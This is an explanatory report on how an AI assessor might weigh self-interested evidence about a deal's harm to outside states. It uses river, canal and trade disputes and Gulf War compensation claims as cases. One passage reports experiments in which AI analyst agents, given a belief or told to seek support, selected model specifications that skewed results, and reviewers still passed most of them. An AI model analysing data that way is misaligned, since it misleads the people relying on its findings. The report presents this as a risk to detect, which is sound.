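# Motivated evidence about a deal's effects on outsiders, and how an AI assessor could handle it

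## What is being assessed, and why would each side bend the evidence?

When two states make a deal, it often affects states that had no part in it. A dam schedule changes the river downstream, and a trade pact can divert a third country's exports. Economists call such an effect an externality. This report calls it a *spillover* and mostly uses the word for harms. Judging whether a deal is acceptable requires estimating the spillover, and most of the data come from governments with a stake in the answer. The *negotiating states*, which make the deal, usually gain if the harm looks small, while an *outside state*, which is not part of the deal but may feel its effects, usually gains if the harm looks large. The *assessor*, here nearly always an AI system, estimates the spillover from what these governments submit.

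*Motivated evidence* is evidence that a source has chosen, framed or altered while standing to gain from a particular conclusion. *Independent data* are data that no interested state produced, selected or could alter. An assessor with plenty of independent data can mostly ignore the states' submissions. An AI system that reads documents and has no instruments of its own, such as river gauges, will often have to rely almost entirely on motivated evidence.

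Even when nobody distorts the evidence, a deal's makers have no natural reason to count an outsider's losses. Segal (1997), in *Contracting with Externalities*, modelled one party offering contracts to many others, where each contract changes the payoffs of people who did not sign it. For example, a buyer who signs an exclusive contract with a monopolist hurts the buyers who did not sign, because a rival becomes less likely to enter the market. Segal measured efficiency by the joint surplus of the contracting parties, and noted that this measure ignores people who take no part in the contracting, such as the employees of a firm in a takeover. It would also ignore a state outside the deal.

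### A river deal

Suppose two upstream states agree on a schedule for filling and running their dams. The schedule is worth 600 to them (all sums are in millions of dollars). It cuts the dry-season flow into a third state by 12%, and each percentage point of lost flow costs that state 40. The true harm is 12 × 40 = 480. The three states together gain 120, but the third state bears all of the harm.

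The assessor does not see the 12 or the 40. It sees two submissions:

| | Cut in dry-season flow | Cost per percentage point | Harm to the outside state | Deal's net value to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 12% | 40 | 480 | +120 |
| Upstream states' report | 4% | 20 | 80 | +520 |
| Outside state's report | 20% | 90 | 1,800 | −1,200 |

The upstream states could also distort the 600, but we treat it as known here. The two reports differ by a factor of 5 on the flow and 4.5 on the cost. Harm is the product of the two, so the totals differ by a factor of 22.5. A much smaller distortion could still make the deal look like a net loss. If the outside state told the truth about the flow but put its cost at 51 per point instead of 40, the harm would come to 612.

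### Who knows what

Estimating the harm to the outside state requires information from both sides. The upstream states know what the deal will do because they have the reservoir designs, the release schedule and the electricity contracts that will determine when water moves. The outside state knows how vulnerable it is, including which farms depend on the river in the dry months, how deep the wells go and how a bad year affected the fisheries.

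The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017) is built around this division. It is the amended text of a treaty that states adopted in Espoo, Finland, in 1991. The state where a project is planned must describe the project to its neighbour and pass on any available information about effects across the border. The neighbour must supply, on request, "reasonably obtainable information" about its own environment.

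The treaty gives interested governments a good deal of discretion. The state of origin has to notify any state "which it considers may be an affected Party", so the government that wants to build is the first to judge who might suffer. Both sides may withhold material that their national laws protect as commercially secret or sensitive for national security. A neighbour that received no notice can ask for an exchange of information. If the two governments then disagree about whether serious harm is likely, either can put the question to an inquiry commission, whose role is to advise.

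An assessor could use this division by trusting each government only on the matter it knows best, but that is unreliable because it is also the matter on which the other side is least able to contradict it. In the river deal, this method gives 4 × 90 = 360, which is closer to 480 than either side's total, but only by luck. The upstream states understated the flow cut by a factor of 3 and the outside state overstated its cost by a factor of 2.25, so the two errors largely cancelled.

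### False data, selective data and sincere belief

The upstream ministry would be submitting false data if its own model gave a 12% cut and it told the assessor 4%. It could instead submit selective data by running the model under thirty sets of assumptions, getting cuts between 4% and 19%, and sending only the run that gave 4%, which is a real result. Interest can also shape honest belief, without any intent to mislead. Officials who have spent ten years on the dam might look at a mixed record and sincerely conclude that the cut will be about 4%.

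Research on environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's effects that many governments require before approving it, makes a similar distinction. In *Stakeholders' manipulation of Environmental Impact Assessment*, Enríquez-de-Salamanca (2017) treats bias as unavoidable wherever interested parties take part, and distinguishes it from manipulation, an illegitimate attempt to alter the decision. She argues that any stakeholder may manipulate the assessment, although the developer is the one usually suspected.

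Sincere bias can be large. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One student acted as plaintiff and the other as defendant in a $100,000 suit, and both predicted what a judge had awarded. The experimenters rewarded accurate predictions, so nobody gained by bluffing. The plaintiffs' predictions still exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, when the judge's actual award was $30,560. In a second group, where students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell to $4,676. Warning people about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier work, since they expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. The participants were students playing for course grades, and ministries may not behave the same way, though the paper cites evidence of the same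 bias in experienced trial lawyers and in negotiators of teachers' contracts.

A wide gap between two submissions does not prove that anyone lied, and a penalty for lying will not affect an official who believes the figure they submit.

Economic theory also sorts evidence by how hard it is for the source to lie. *Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no effort or risk to make and that nobody can check, such as an outside state's assurance that its farmers will be ruined. *Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that a source can withhold but cannot fake, such as tamper-proof gauge records. Much real evidence falls between these and carries a *misreporting cost*, which is the effort, risk or damage to reputation that a source faces for departing from the truth. *Discounting* means moving an estimate less, or differently, because of the source's motive. Psychologists use *motivational vigilance*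 for the general habit of adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives.

### The usual means

All four wrong figures in the river deal could come from accurate numbers.

Suppose the river normally carries 1,000 cubic metres per second in the dry season and will carry 880 after the dams, a 12% cut. If the upstream states compare 880 with the average of a drought-ridden decade, say 917, the cut is 4%. If the outside state compares it with a wet decade that averaged 1,100, the cut is 20%. Each side has chosen a convenient baseline. Choosing a baseline is also a problem on real rivers. In *Scientific Perspectives on the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam*, a presentation about the dam on the Nile, Wheeler assumed that Egypt releases 55.5 billion cubic metres a year and Sudan withdraws 16 billion, but had to add that these values were for the study only and were not agreed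 reference numbers.

Each side can also distort the cost. If half of the 40 per point is lost irrigation and the rest is damage to fisheries and drinking water, an upstream study that covers only irrigation will arrive at 20. Narrow scope like this was also an issue in the dispute over the Xayaburi dam on the Mekong. The outside state can get to 90 by presenting a worst case as the expected one. Suppose each point costs 90 in a drought year, which comes one year in six, and 30 in the other five. The average is (90 + 5 × 30) / 6 = 40, and the 90 is accurate only for drought years.

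A government can also choose a statistical model for the result it gives. Many modelling choices are defensible, and a source that tries enough of them can usually find a result it likes. AI has made this very easy. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents real datasets on four disputed questions, including whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute and a request to analyse the data rigorously, but no request for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and picked one to report. Agents given opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened with each round and again when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, a smaller gap remained even after the experimenters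 scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

Reviewers passed most of these reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts agreed with one another only weakly, so a pass is weak evidence that a report is sound, but reports from both camps passed. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a finance ministry could commission a thousand for less than a consultant charges for a week.

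Other evidence makes it less certain than that experiment suggests that belief alone can bend an analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 AI analyses on three datasets. Telling the analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but telling it to look for support made a large one. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions. For human analysts the evidence is contested. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 teams working on the same immigration data and reported that researchers' policy views shaped their findings. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of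 Research Findings*, reanalysed the study and traced the association to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 contrary data points from four teams. But a government that wants a favourable model does not have to rely on unconscious bias, because it can instruct its analysts to look for support.

A developer can also hire a consultant who will favor the project without being told to. Most governments require the developer to pay for the impact assessment, according to the environmental magazine Ensia, and consultants who write strict assessments risk being blacklisted by other developers. After some years, the consultants still in business are the accommodating ones, even if each writes only what they believe. Transparency International's *Strengthening the independence of EPAs and participation in EIAs* describes a more direct method, in which project proponents bribe the assessors.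 Ensia also reports that assessments for large dams in Brazilian Amazonia consistently underestimated the area the reservoirs would flood, by 65% on average. Random error would have produced some overestimates too. The pattern is consistent with vested interest, but also with assessors all leaving out the same things.

### The direction of a lie depends on the use of the report

The assessor cannot simply raise whatever the negotiating states report and lower whatever the outside state reports, because this rule fails when a report feeds into a decision in an unusual way. The standard demonstration comes from pollution control.

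In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel considered a regulator who can estimate the damage pollution does but does not know firms' clean-up costs, and so asks them. According to the summary in Caffera and Stranlund's *Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Tax with Asymmetric Information*, firms will understate these costs if the regulator uses the reports to set a pollution charge, and overstate them if it uses the reports to set the number of pollution licences.

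An invented example shows why. Let *X* be the amount of pollution, and suppose one more unit does damage equal to *X*. The firms' true cost of removing one more unit is 12 − *X*, so cleaning up is free at first, when they emit 12, and costs more as they cut further. The best level of pollution is *X* = 6, where the damage from one more unit equals the cost of removing it, and the right charge is 6 per unit.

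Under a charge, the firms report half their true cost. The regulator solves (12 − *X*)/2 = *X*, expects pollution of 4, and sets the charge at 4. The firms pay it and pollute up to *X* = 8, where cleaning one more unit really costs 4. Under licences, the same firms report double their true cost. The regulator solves 2(12 − *X*) = *X* and issues 8 licences, which then trade at a price of 4. The two lies are opposite, but both result in pollution of 8 at a price of 4.

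With nothing to restrain them, firms will understate their costs as far as they can. In the example, the truth costs them 54 in charges and cleaning together, reporting half their true costs brings the bill down to 40, and reporting that cleaning is free brings it to zero. Bulckaen (1997), in *Emissions Charge and Asymmetric Information*, showed that there is a limit to how far firms gain by understating their costs if the regulator makes each firm behave as its own report implies. Firms that report half their true costs must then cut pollution to 4, and their bill is 48, which is still less than 54. Any lower report makes the bill rise again, up to 72 for firms that called cleaning free and now have to do all of it. Holding a source to its own report therefore creates a misreporting cost, but it doesn't make the source honest. Caffera and Stranlund found that firms understate their costs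 however strictly the regulator enforces, and that weak enforcement can remove the limit altogether. Bulckaen also notes that the incentive to lie vanishes if each unit of pollution does the same damage however much there is, because the right charge then does not depend on the firms' costs.

Keeping the use of the reports secret may not stop either side from lying. In *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) mention the idea that firms might then tell the truth for want of a better strategy, but they think firms would more likely exaggerate what it costs to avoid pollution. They say this in a note and don't prove it, but it is plausible that governments, too, would guess how their reports will be used and lie accordingly.

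If the harm estimate sets the compensation in the river deal, the upstream states keep every million they take off the estimate, and the outside state may receive every million it adds. The claims that followed the Gulf War of 1990–91 are a large real example. Exaggeration in those claims can be roughly measured by the *award ratio*, which is the compensation a tribunal grants divided by the compensation claimed. But if the treaty instead requires the upstream states to halve whatever flow cut they report, they would do well to report 24%, since half of that is the 12% they wanted. An assessor that automatically revised their figure upward would then add to the exaggeration. Kwerel's regulator had an easier job than the river assessor, since it could estimate the damage itself and had to ask only about the costs.

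Outside states also have reasons to understate harm. A government whose capital would run short of water after three weeks of low flow may not want the neighbour that controls the dam to know this. The figure would help the government win compensation, but the neighbour could use it to judge how much pressure it could apply. The Espoo treaty's national security exception lets the government withhold the figure. A small state that buys its electricity from the upstream states, or ships its goods through them, might decide not to complain. This last case is inferred from incentives and is not a documented pattern, but silence has legal consequences. Under the same treaty, if the affected state does not reply to the notification in time, the remaining duties to assess and consult no longer apply. An assessor would make a similar mistake if it treated the lack of a complaint as evidence of no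 harm.

Upstream states may sometimes exaggerate a dam's effects too. A government that wants to use its dam as a threat doesn't want a study showing that the dam has little effect downstream.

### How much can the assessor check?

An assessor may have more or less independent data. In the extreme case, it has only the two submissions. It can look for contradictions within each one and consider who gains from what, but it has no outside facts to check either against.

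A little above that, it has general knowledge of how reservoirs work, what similar dams did elsewhere, and what irrigation water is usually worth. This knowledge will not yield the 12 or the 40, but it can rule some claims out. If the planned reservoirs can hold back at most 15% of the dry-season flow, a claimed cut of 20% cannot be right. An AI system has a lot of this kind of knowledge, but some of it may come from the same governments. A journal article that takes its flow records from the upstream water ministry is not independent data, whoever wrote it, and neither is a news report that repeats the outside state's crop-loss figures.

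In other cases a few facts can be checked, and it matters a great deal which ones. In the river deal, the submissions put the harm anywhere between 80 and 1,800. If an independent gauge puts the flow cut at 12%, the range narrows to between 240 and 1,080. If an independent survey puts the cost at 40 per percentage point, the range is 160 to 800. Either fact removes most of the disagreement, but neither shows whether the harm is above or below the 600 that the deal is worth. The gauge also needs to have been run for years before the dams, by someone other than the upstream states, or the two sides will still dispute the baseline.

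## How have states understated the harm to their neighbours?

The river deal example stipulates a true harm of 480. In real disputes the true figure is seldom known, so the best evidence of understatement comes from cases where someone other than the builder reviewed the builder's evidence. One of the most detailed reviews concerns a dam on the Mekong.

### The Xayaburi dam

Laos planned the Xayaburi dam in the north of the country, and Thailand agreed to help finance it and buy most of the power. Cambodia and Vietnam lie downstream. All four belong to the Mekong River Commission, whose rules require "prior consultation" on such a dam, which lets the other members examine its likely effects on them. Laos submitted the project documents in September 2010. In April 2011 the four governments failed to agree on the dam and referred the question to their ministers.

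International Rivers' *Pöyry's Role in the Xayaburi Dam Controversy* (2013) reports that the dam's environmental impact assessment covered only the first 10 kilometres downstream, while most scientists expected effects over several hundred kilometres. Every statement in a study with that boundary can be accurate, and the study can still report no harm to Cambodia or Vietnam, because both are much farther downstream. An assessor can catch this by comparing the area a study covers with how far the project's effects should reach.

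Cambodia and Vietnam asked Laos to postpone the dam and study the cross-border effects. In May 2011 Laos instead hired Pöyry Energy, the Zurich subsidiary of a Finnish engineering group, to judge whether the project met the Commission's design guidance and took the neighbours' comments into account. Pöyry worked from existing documents and collected no new data. In its report that August, Pöyry called the project "principally in compliance", identified more than 40 studies that still had to be done, and recommended building in the meantime.

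International Rivers, which campaigns against large dams, accused Pöyry of a conflict of interest. Pöyry was already working on another Lao dam, Nam Ngum 2, with Ch. Karnchang, the Thai company building Xayaburi. In a statement carried by Eco-Business, Pöyry replied that it had "no conflict of interest" and no special relationship with Ch. Karnchang, which was only a minority shareholder in Nam Ngum 2. That is a reasonable answer about Ch. Karnchang, but the stronger part of the charge is that Pöyry's own report mentioned its nomination as the Lao government's engineer for Xayaburi, a job that depended on the dam going ahead. Pöyry announced in November 2012 that it had taken the job. This doesn't prove that Pöyry shaded its findings, but it did stand to gain from findings that favoured the dam.

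At Vietnam's request, the Commission's own staff and outside experts then checked Pöyry's work point by point. The result was the Mekong River Commission Secretariat's *Observations and Comments on the Pöyry Report on the Xayaburi Hydropower Project* (2011). The reviewers thought that Pöyry had added something useful, especially its new ideas for letting sediment through the dam. They then judged how far the project would meet the Commission's guidance if Laos followed all of Pöyry's advice:

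| Topic | Would the project comply? | Main gaps in Pöyry's report |
|---|---|---|
| Fish passage and fisheries | Partly | Weak plans for fish moving both up and down the river; little on fishing livelihoods |
| Sediment and nutrients | More or less | Too little time for modelling |
| Water quality and ecosystems | More or less | Nothing on nutrients, or on rapid changes in flow as the turbines follow demand for power |
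| Navigation | Almost fully | None |
| Dam safety | Partly | No independent safety panel; earthquake and dam-break studies unfinished |

Pöyry reasoned that the river between the Chinese border and Pak Chom, a point below the dam, carries about 5% of the sediment that reaches the Mekong delta. It concluded that the delta would lose at most 5%, even if Xayaburi trapped everything that reached it. The reviewers accepted the 5% figure, which matched the Mekong River Commission Secretariat's own table, but objected to its use out of context because other dams are cutting the rest of the supply. As an invented example, suppose 100 tonnes now reach the delta, 5 of them by way of Xayaburi, and other dams later stop 60 of the remaining 95. Xayaburi's 5 tonnes would then be 12.5% of the 40 that still arrive.

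Other faults took specialist knowledge to spot. Pöyry suggested that "fish-friendly" turbines would limit deaths among fish swimming downstream. The fisheries experts called this a common misconception and put mortality with such turbines at over 95%. Pöyry also allowed four to six months for sediment modelling, which the reviewers thought too short even to build the model and run the necessary experiments. An AI system with no data of its own might catch both faults, since the knowledge needed is not specific to the Mekong.

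The reviewers objected mainly to the timing of the missing studies. Pöyry wanted most of them done during construction, while the reviewers wanted at least two years of baseline data on fish before construction started. A study finished when the dam is half built can still change the design of a fish ladder, but it is unlikely to stop the dam. Pöyry had admitted that nobody had adequately assessed the cross-border effects, but it recommended building anyway, and so treated an unknown harm as acceptable.

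The critics were selective too. International Rivers wrote that Pöyry had recommended construction "because there will be no transboundary impacts", which is hard to reconcile with the admission just mentioned. It quoted the Secretariat's verdict on fish and dam safety, where the project did worst, but left out the better marks for sediment, water quality and navigation. But it did catch the Lao government in an overstatement. Laos had hired a French company, Compagnie Nationale du Rhône, to review Pöyry's work on sediment, and afterwards presented that review as proof that the work was sound. The company then said publicly that it had not examined fisheries and that its sediment solutions were still "conceptual".

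Nobody in this exchange measured the harm to Cambodia or Vietnam, so it does not show how much Laos understated that harm. Monitoring since the dam opened in October 2019 has not settled the question. Within a few months, stretches of the Mekong that normally run brown had turned a clear blue-green, which the Commission linked to very low flow and a loss of fine sediment. This fits the sediment experts' warnings, but the region was in a severe drought at the time and dams in China had been trapping sediment for years, so the colour of the water does not show how much of the loss Xayaburi caused. Separating these causes requires good records from before construction, which the Secretariat had asked for.

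### Cambodia as the upstream state

Cambodia, one of the outside states in the Xayaburi dispute, is the builder in a newer dispute over the Funan Techo canal. The canal is to run from the Mekong system near Phnom Penh to the Gulf of Thailand, next to Vietnam's part of the delta. In August 2023 Cambodia notified the Mekong River Commission of the canal, with assurances that it would not significantly affect the river's flow. It classed the canal as a tributary project, which requires only notification under the Commission's rules. Drawing on the main river in the dry season requires prior consultation, the procedure used for Xayaburi. Vietnam asked for more information. Cambodia held a ground-breaking ceremony in August 2024 and signed an investment agreement with a Chinese state-owned company in April 2025.

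The choice of category matters more here than any single number because it determines how much evidence the neighbour gets to see. The assurance about flow may also be true but miss part of the harm. A canal's banks can stop floodwater from spreading across the plain, and the volume of water withdrawn doesn't measure that effect. Vietnam's complaints need the same care because Vietnam has a commercial reason to oppose the canal. Cambodia wants it partly so that Cambodian cargo no longer has to pass through Vietnamese ports.

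### The Bystroe Canal

Ukraine's Bystroe Canal was one state's project rather than a deal, but Ukraine had the same incentive to play down harm to a neighbour. In 2004 it began dredging a shipping channel through its side of the Danube delta, close to the Romanian border. Romania objected, citing the delta's fish and birds, but it also had a rival waterway to protect, the Sulina Canal. Early reports suggested that the new canal would be three times cheaper to pass through than the Sulina, according to *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008), a magazine article from the ICPDR, the international commission that protects the Danube.

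Both countries belonged to the Espoo treaty, which required them to notify neighbours. Ukraine said it had notified Romania in a series of notes from December 2002 onwards. It handed over its impact assessment in August 2004, four months after approving the first phase. The treaty's Implementation Committee, in findings published by UNECE, concluded that none of this met the treaty's requirements. Ukraine explained that it had not expected significant harm across the border and so had seen no need to follow the treaty in detail. It had decided this alone, though the two governments were supposed to examine the question of harm together.

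Romania then became the first state to use the treaty's inquiry procedure. UNECE's text of the treaty sets it out as follows:

1. The state that fears harm asks the treaty's secretariat for an inquiry into whether the project is likely to have a significant adverse effect across the border.
2. Each side appoints one scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a third as president. The president may not be a national, resident or employee of either state, or have dealt with the matter before.
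3. If a side fails to appoint its expert, or the two experts cannot settle on a president, UNECE's Executive Secretary makes the appointment.
4. Both states must hand over all relevant documents and help the commission to call witnesses. If one of them stays away, the commission can carry on without it.
5. The commission gives its opinion within two months of its creation, or four if it needs more time. The majority view prevails, and any dissent goes into the opinion.

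The two states split the cost of the inquiry equally. Romania asked for the inquiry in August 2004, but by the spring of 2005 it had stalled for lack of money because Ukraine had not yet paid its share (UNECE, 2005). Ukraine expressed regret and promised to pay by the end of May, so the delay may have been ordinary bureaucracy. But a builder who wanted to delay an inquiry could do so by withholding payment. Governments later discussed advancing money from a trust fund to get future inquiries started, according to UNECE's *Report of the Working Group on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007).

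The commission delivered its opinion on 10 July 2006, almost two years after the request. It found unanimously that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The Government of Romania's *Proposed navigable waterway in the Bystroe Estuary* (2014) lists the six effects it identified:

- changes in flow and water level that would destroy floodplain habitat for fish and birds
- loss of habitat to dredging, bank protection and heaps of dredged soil
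- more suspended sediment downstream, which affects fish
- cloudier seawater where ships dump the soil
- repeated dredging that would keep fish habitat from recovering
- the combined effect of all this, together with shipping, over a large area and a long time

The commission's unanimity is the strongest part of this evidence, because one of its three members was an expert on Ukraine's side who could have recorded a dissent. But the commission answered only whether significant harm was likely and did not estimate its monetary value. An assessor could therefore use the opinion to reject a claim of zero harm, but not to choose between, say, 80 and 480.

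The opinion did little to change Ukraine's conduct at first. ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) reports that dredging resumed in November 2006. The Implementation Committee found that Ukraine had completed an environmental approval of the second phase in October 2006, using an assessment that still denied significant cross-border harm. In June 2007, Ukraine told the Committee that the final decision on that phase would be a local construction permit, which nobody had yet granted. The Committee, which was set up to check on governments, relied on this statement when it completed its findings in January 2008. UNECE records that the Committee learned three weeks later that the government had made the final decision on 28 December 2007, and had to revise its findings.

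Romania's own evidence was open to dispute. In 2014 Romania reported that 78% of the bird species nesting around Musura Bay, near the canal, had suffered (seven of nine), but some of the counts do not fit the explanation that the canal was the cause. Breeding pairs of avocets rose from 10 in 2002 to 80 in 2011, through years of dredging and shipping, and then fell to none in 2012. Ukraine said that it did only small-scale dredging in 2012 and 2013. Romania gave no counts for a colony beyond the canal's reach, which would have helped to rule out other causes. It conceded that working out the dredging's effect on sturgeon was "very difficult", but then said the damage would obviously resemble that from building the Sulina channel. Ukraine rejected the Romanian experts' findings, and the two countries agreed in 2013 to exchange data and monitor the delta jointly with Moldova.

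The treaty's members formally cautioned Ukraine in 2008, and the caution was still in force in December 2020, according to the Ukrainian organisation EPL. In December 2023, Ukraine's environment minister announced that the two countries had resolved the dispute, the Kyiv Independent reported. Romania's environment ministry said that Ukraine could continue work on the channel if it respected environmental rules, and Ukraine declared that it had taken the steps needed to end the original project, according to Romania Insider's *Ukraine, Romania settle dispute over Bystroye channel in Danube Delta* (2023). The two governments announced agreement on procedure, and neither announcement included a figure for the damage.

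### Itaipu

In 1973 Brazil and Paraguay signed a treaty to build Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam on the stretch of the Paraná River that forms their border. Argentina, just downstream, wanted technical data and consultation before construction. Brazil resisted, since a duty to supply data could let a neighbour delay the works. The United Nations General Assembly had attempted a compromise in December 1972. Its resolution called on states to share technical data about works that might harm a neighbour, but added that the neighbour should not use this to delay the works.

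Argentina said that sudden changes in the river's level would disrupt shipping, and that Itaipu would interfere with Corpus, a dam it was planning downstream with Paraguay. Some Argentines also feared that Brazil could flood Buenos Aires by opening the gates. Some of these claims have held up better than others. Brazil and Paraguay took the shipping problem seriously enough to accept limits in the *Agreement on Parana River Projects* (1979). Itaipu may not normally change the river's level at the three-country border by more than 50 centimetres in an hour or two metres in a day. Itaipu and Corpus did conflict, but Corpus would also affect Itaipu, because a higher reservoir at Corpus would raise the water at the foot of Itaipu and reduce the power its turbines can produce. The three governments capped the Corpus reservoir at 105 metres above sea level and based Itaipu's permitted output on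 18 turbines. Argentina and Paraguay have never built Corpus, so nobody has been able to test the forecasts about how the two dams would affect each other. The agreement has no provision about flooding Buenos Aires, and no such flood has happened.

A negotiated limit is weak evidence of harm, because a government may accept a limit to end a quarrel. The limit may also prevent the harm, which would make the original warning look exaggerated even if it was correct. An assessor who judged Argentina's honesty by what later happened to shipping would have to allow for this.

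The *Agreement on Parana River Projects* also dealt directly with motivated evidence. The three governments accepted that the seriousness of any major harm "shall not be determined unilaterally", either by the states that caused it or by the state that alleged it. They did not name an independent body to decide instead, and promised only to examine each case as quickly as possible. They were more precise about data. The operators of the two dams were to exchange information about the river, and Brazil and Paraguay said in advance that they would fill Itaipu's reservoir in 15 to 20 days in late 1982, while keeping at least 5,000 cubic metres per second flowing past the Argentine city of Posadas. The downstream state can easily check a forecast like that with its own gauges.

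### Trade deals

Countries that make a trade deal have had to supply the evidence about it since the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Article XXIV lets countries form a free trade area or a customs union if they do not raise their barriers to everyone else. They must notify the other GATT members, now the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and give them enough information to examine the deal.

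The examinations rarely had any result, because the committees of governments that carried them out worked by consensus and included the deal's own members. A finding that a deal broke the rules therefore needed the consent of the countries that had made it. Since 2006 the WTO's staff have instead written a "factual presentation" of each deal. They base it mainly on tariff schedules and import statistics from the deal's members, and they must avoid value judgements. Governments have often submitted their notifications and data late. The procedure has produced a useful public record of which countries charge what tariffs on which goods, but it does not estimate the harm to outsiders, and nobody at the WTO has the task of doing so.

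An outside state is better placed here than in a river dispute, because it has customs records of its exports to the deal's members, and the members record the same shipments as imports. Officials compile both sets of figures routinely, before any dispute and mostly for other reasons. An AI assessor can compare them, and a large mismatch is a reason to look closer. But the assessor cannot tell from these records how much the outside state would have sold without the deal. Somebody has to model that, and the choice of model can be manipulated in all the ways described earlier.

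### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Counting these cases would not show whether builders usually hide harm, because the disputes are on record only where a neighbour noticed a problem, had the means to complain and found somewhere to take the complaint. There is usually no dispute to study where a government reported honestly and the neighbour was satisfied, where a government hid the harm so well that the neighbour never traced it to the deal, or where the neighbour was too weak or dependent to object.

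We can't tell from disputes alone how often states hide serious harm to their neighbours. Suppose that states make 100 deals and hide serious harm in 20 of them. Neighbours discover and dispute 10 of these, and also dispute 5 of the 80 honest deals. Two-thirds of the 15 disputes then involve hidden harm, although the true rate across all deals is 20%. If states instead hid harm in 60 deals, and neighbours still disputed only 10 of these and 5 of the 40 honest ones, the share of disputes involving hidden harm would still be two-thirds, but the true rate would be 60%.

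An AI system has likely read a great deal about Xayaburi and almost nothing about dams that nobody fought over, so it may badly overestimate or underestimate how often governments hide harm. The cases are more useful for showing an assessor what to check, namely where a study's boundary lies, what a percentage is a percentage of, who chose the procedure, and whether the missing studies will arrive in time to affect the decision.

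## How far do states overstate the harm done to them?

Outside states have a reason to exaggerate, but river disputes seldom show by how much, because nobody puts a price on the harm. Argentina's warnings about the Itaipu dam, for instance, never went to a tribunal that could value the harm. Two large records do include both the sum that states claimed and the sum that a neutral body then set. The UN Compensation Commission handled claims against Iraq for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and WTO arbitrators decide how much trade a country has lost when another breaks the rules. Neither record concerns the side effects of a deal, but the claimants were in much the same position as an outside state, since they knew their own losses best and gained from a larger figure.

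### Claims against Iraq

In 1991 the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss from the invasion, including environmental damage, and created the Commission to decide the claims. *Legal Liability for Environmental Damage* (Payne 2016) explains that the money came from Iraq's oil revenues, at first 30% of them. Payne had worked on the environmental claims as a lawyer for the Commission.

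The figures below come from the UN Compensation Commission's *Summary of compensation sought, awarded and paid by category of claim*, and the descriptions of the government claims come from its *Category F*.

| Class | Claims | Sought ($ billion) | Awarded ($ billion) | Award ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed sums for individuals | 3.46 | 3.15 | 91.16% |
| F1 | Evacuations; damage to property of governments and international organisations | 18.90 | 0.29 | 1.54% |
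| F2 | Governments of Jordan and Saudi Arabia | 18.42 | 0.26 | 1.44% |
| F3 | Government of Kuwait, except environmental claims | 113.91 | 8.26 | 7.25% |
| F4 | Environmental damage | 84.90 | 5.26 | 6.2% |
| All | Including classes not shown here | 352.53 | 52.38 | 14.86% |

The four classes of government claims together had an award ratio of about 6%. The other claims, mostly from individuals and companies, had a ratio of about 33%.

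Class A has the highest ratio because claimants could not choose the amount, although ineligible people could still apply. The Commission accepted 92% of these claims and paid 91% of the amount claimed. By contrast, it awarded something on 60 of the Kuwaiti government's 62 claims, but only 7% of the amount claimed. Most of these claims combined several types of loss, so the Commission could reject whole items and still count the claim as successful.

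A ratio can also be low when nobody's figure was much too high. Egypt's central bank filed one consolidated claim on behalf of Egyptian workers, made up of about 1.24 million smaller claims totaling $491 million. The Commission awarded $84 million, or 17%. It accepted only 18% of the smaller claims and paid an average of $377 on each, compared with an average of $396 claimed across all of them. So it seems to have made nearly all of the cut by rejecting claims outright rather than by reducing the ones it accepted.

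### How the environmental panel worked

The environmental claims concern the harms most like the spillovers of a dam or a canal. Six governments in the region claimed compensation for the effects of smoke from burning oil wells, oil in the Gulf, military traffic across the desert, and refugees' use of scarce water and grazing land. Several governments outside the region claimed for the cost of helping. Three commissioners, from Ghana, the United States and Germany, reviewed these claims between 2000 and 2005.

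The panel had an unusual answer to the shortage of evidence, which was to pay for some. At the request of five claimant governments, the Commission's governing body agreed to separate out the cost of damage studies and decide those claims first. The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2001) deals with 107 such claims, for just over $1 billion. The panel did not demand proof of damage at this stage, because that would "deprive the claimant of the opportunity to generate the very evidence" it needed. It looked at four things instead:

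- whether pollution or other effects of the invasion could have reached the claimant's territory at all
- whether they could have reached the particular place or resource, and by what route
- whether there was any evidence of damage or of a risk of damage
- whether the study had a reasonable prospect of producing something useful for the main claim

A study that found no damage could count as useful too. The panel made clear that paying for a study did not commit it to any decision on the main claim.

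The claimants ran these studies themselves, so the data were not independent. The panel tried to control this through its own experts, whom the Commission hired in toxicology, marine biology, epidemiology, economics, accounting and other fields. They reported on every proposed study, compared its methods with accepted scientific standards, and suggested changes to its design and budget. The panel could not make an award on a government's explanation alone, and it paid nothing for a finished study if the government could not show that it had spent the money.

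Iraq had a limited part in this. Payne describes the procedure as inquisitorial, meaning that the Commission's staff and commissioners gathered and tested the evidence themselves rather than leaving this to two opposing sides. Iraq received copies of the environmental claims and replied in writing, and the compensation fund paid for Iraq's lawyers and technical experts. When Iraq asked for a hearing on the damage studies, the panel held one in January 2001 but limited it to two legal questions: whether the cost of a study could count as environmental damage, and whether that cost could be a direct result of the invasion.

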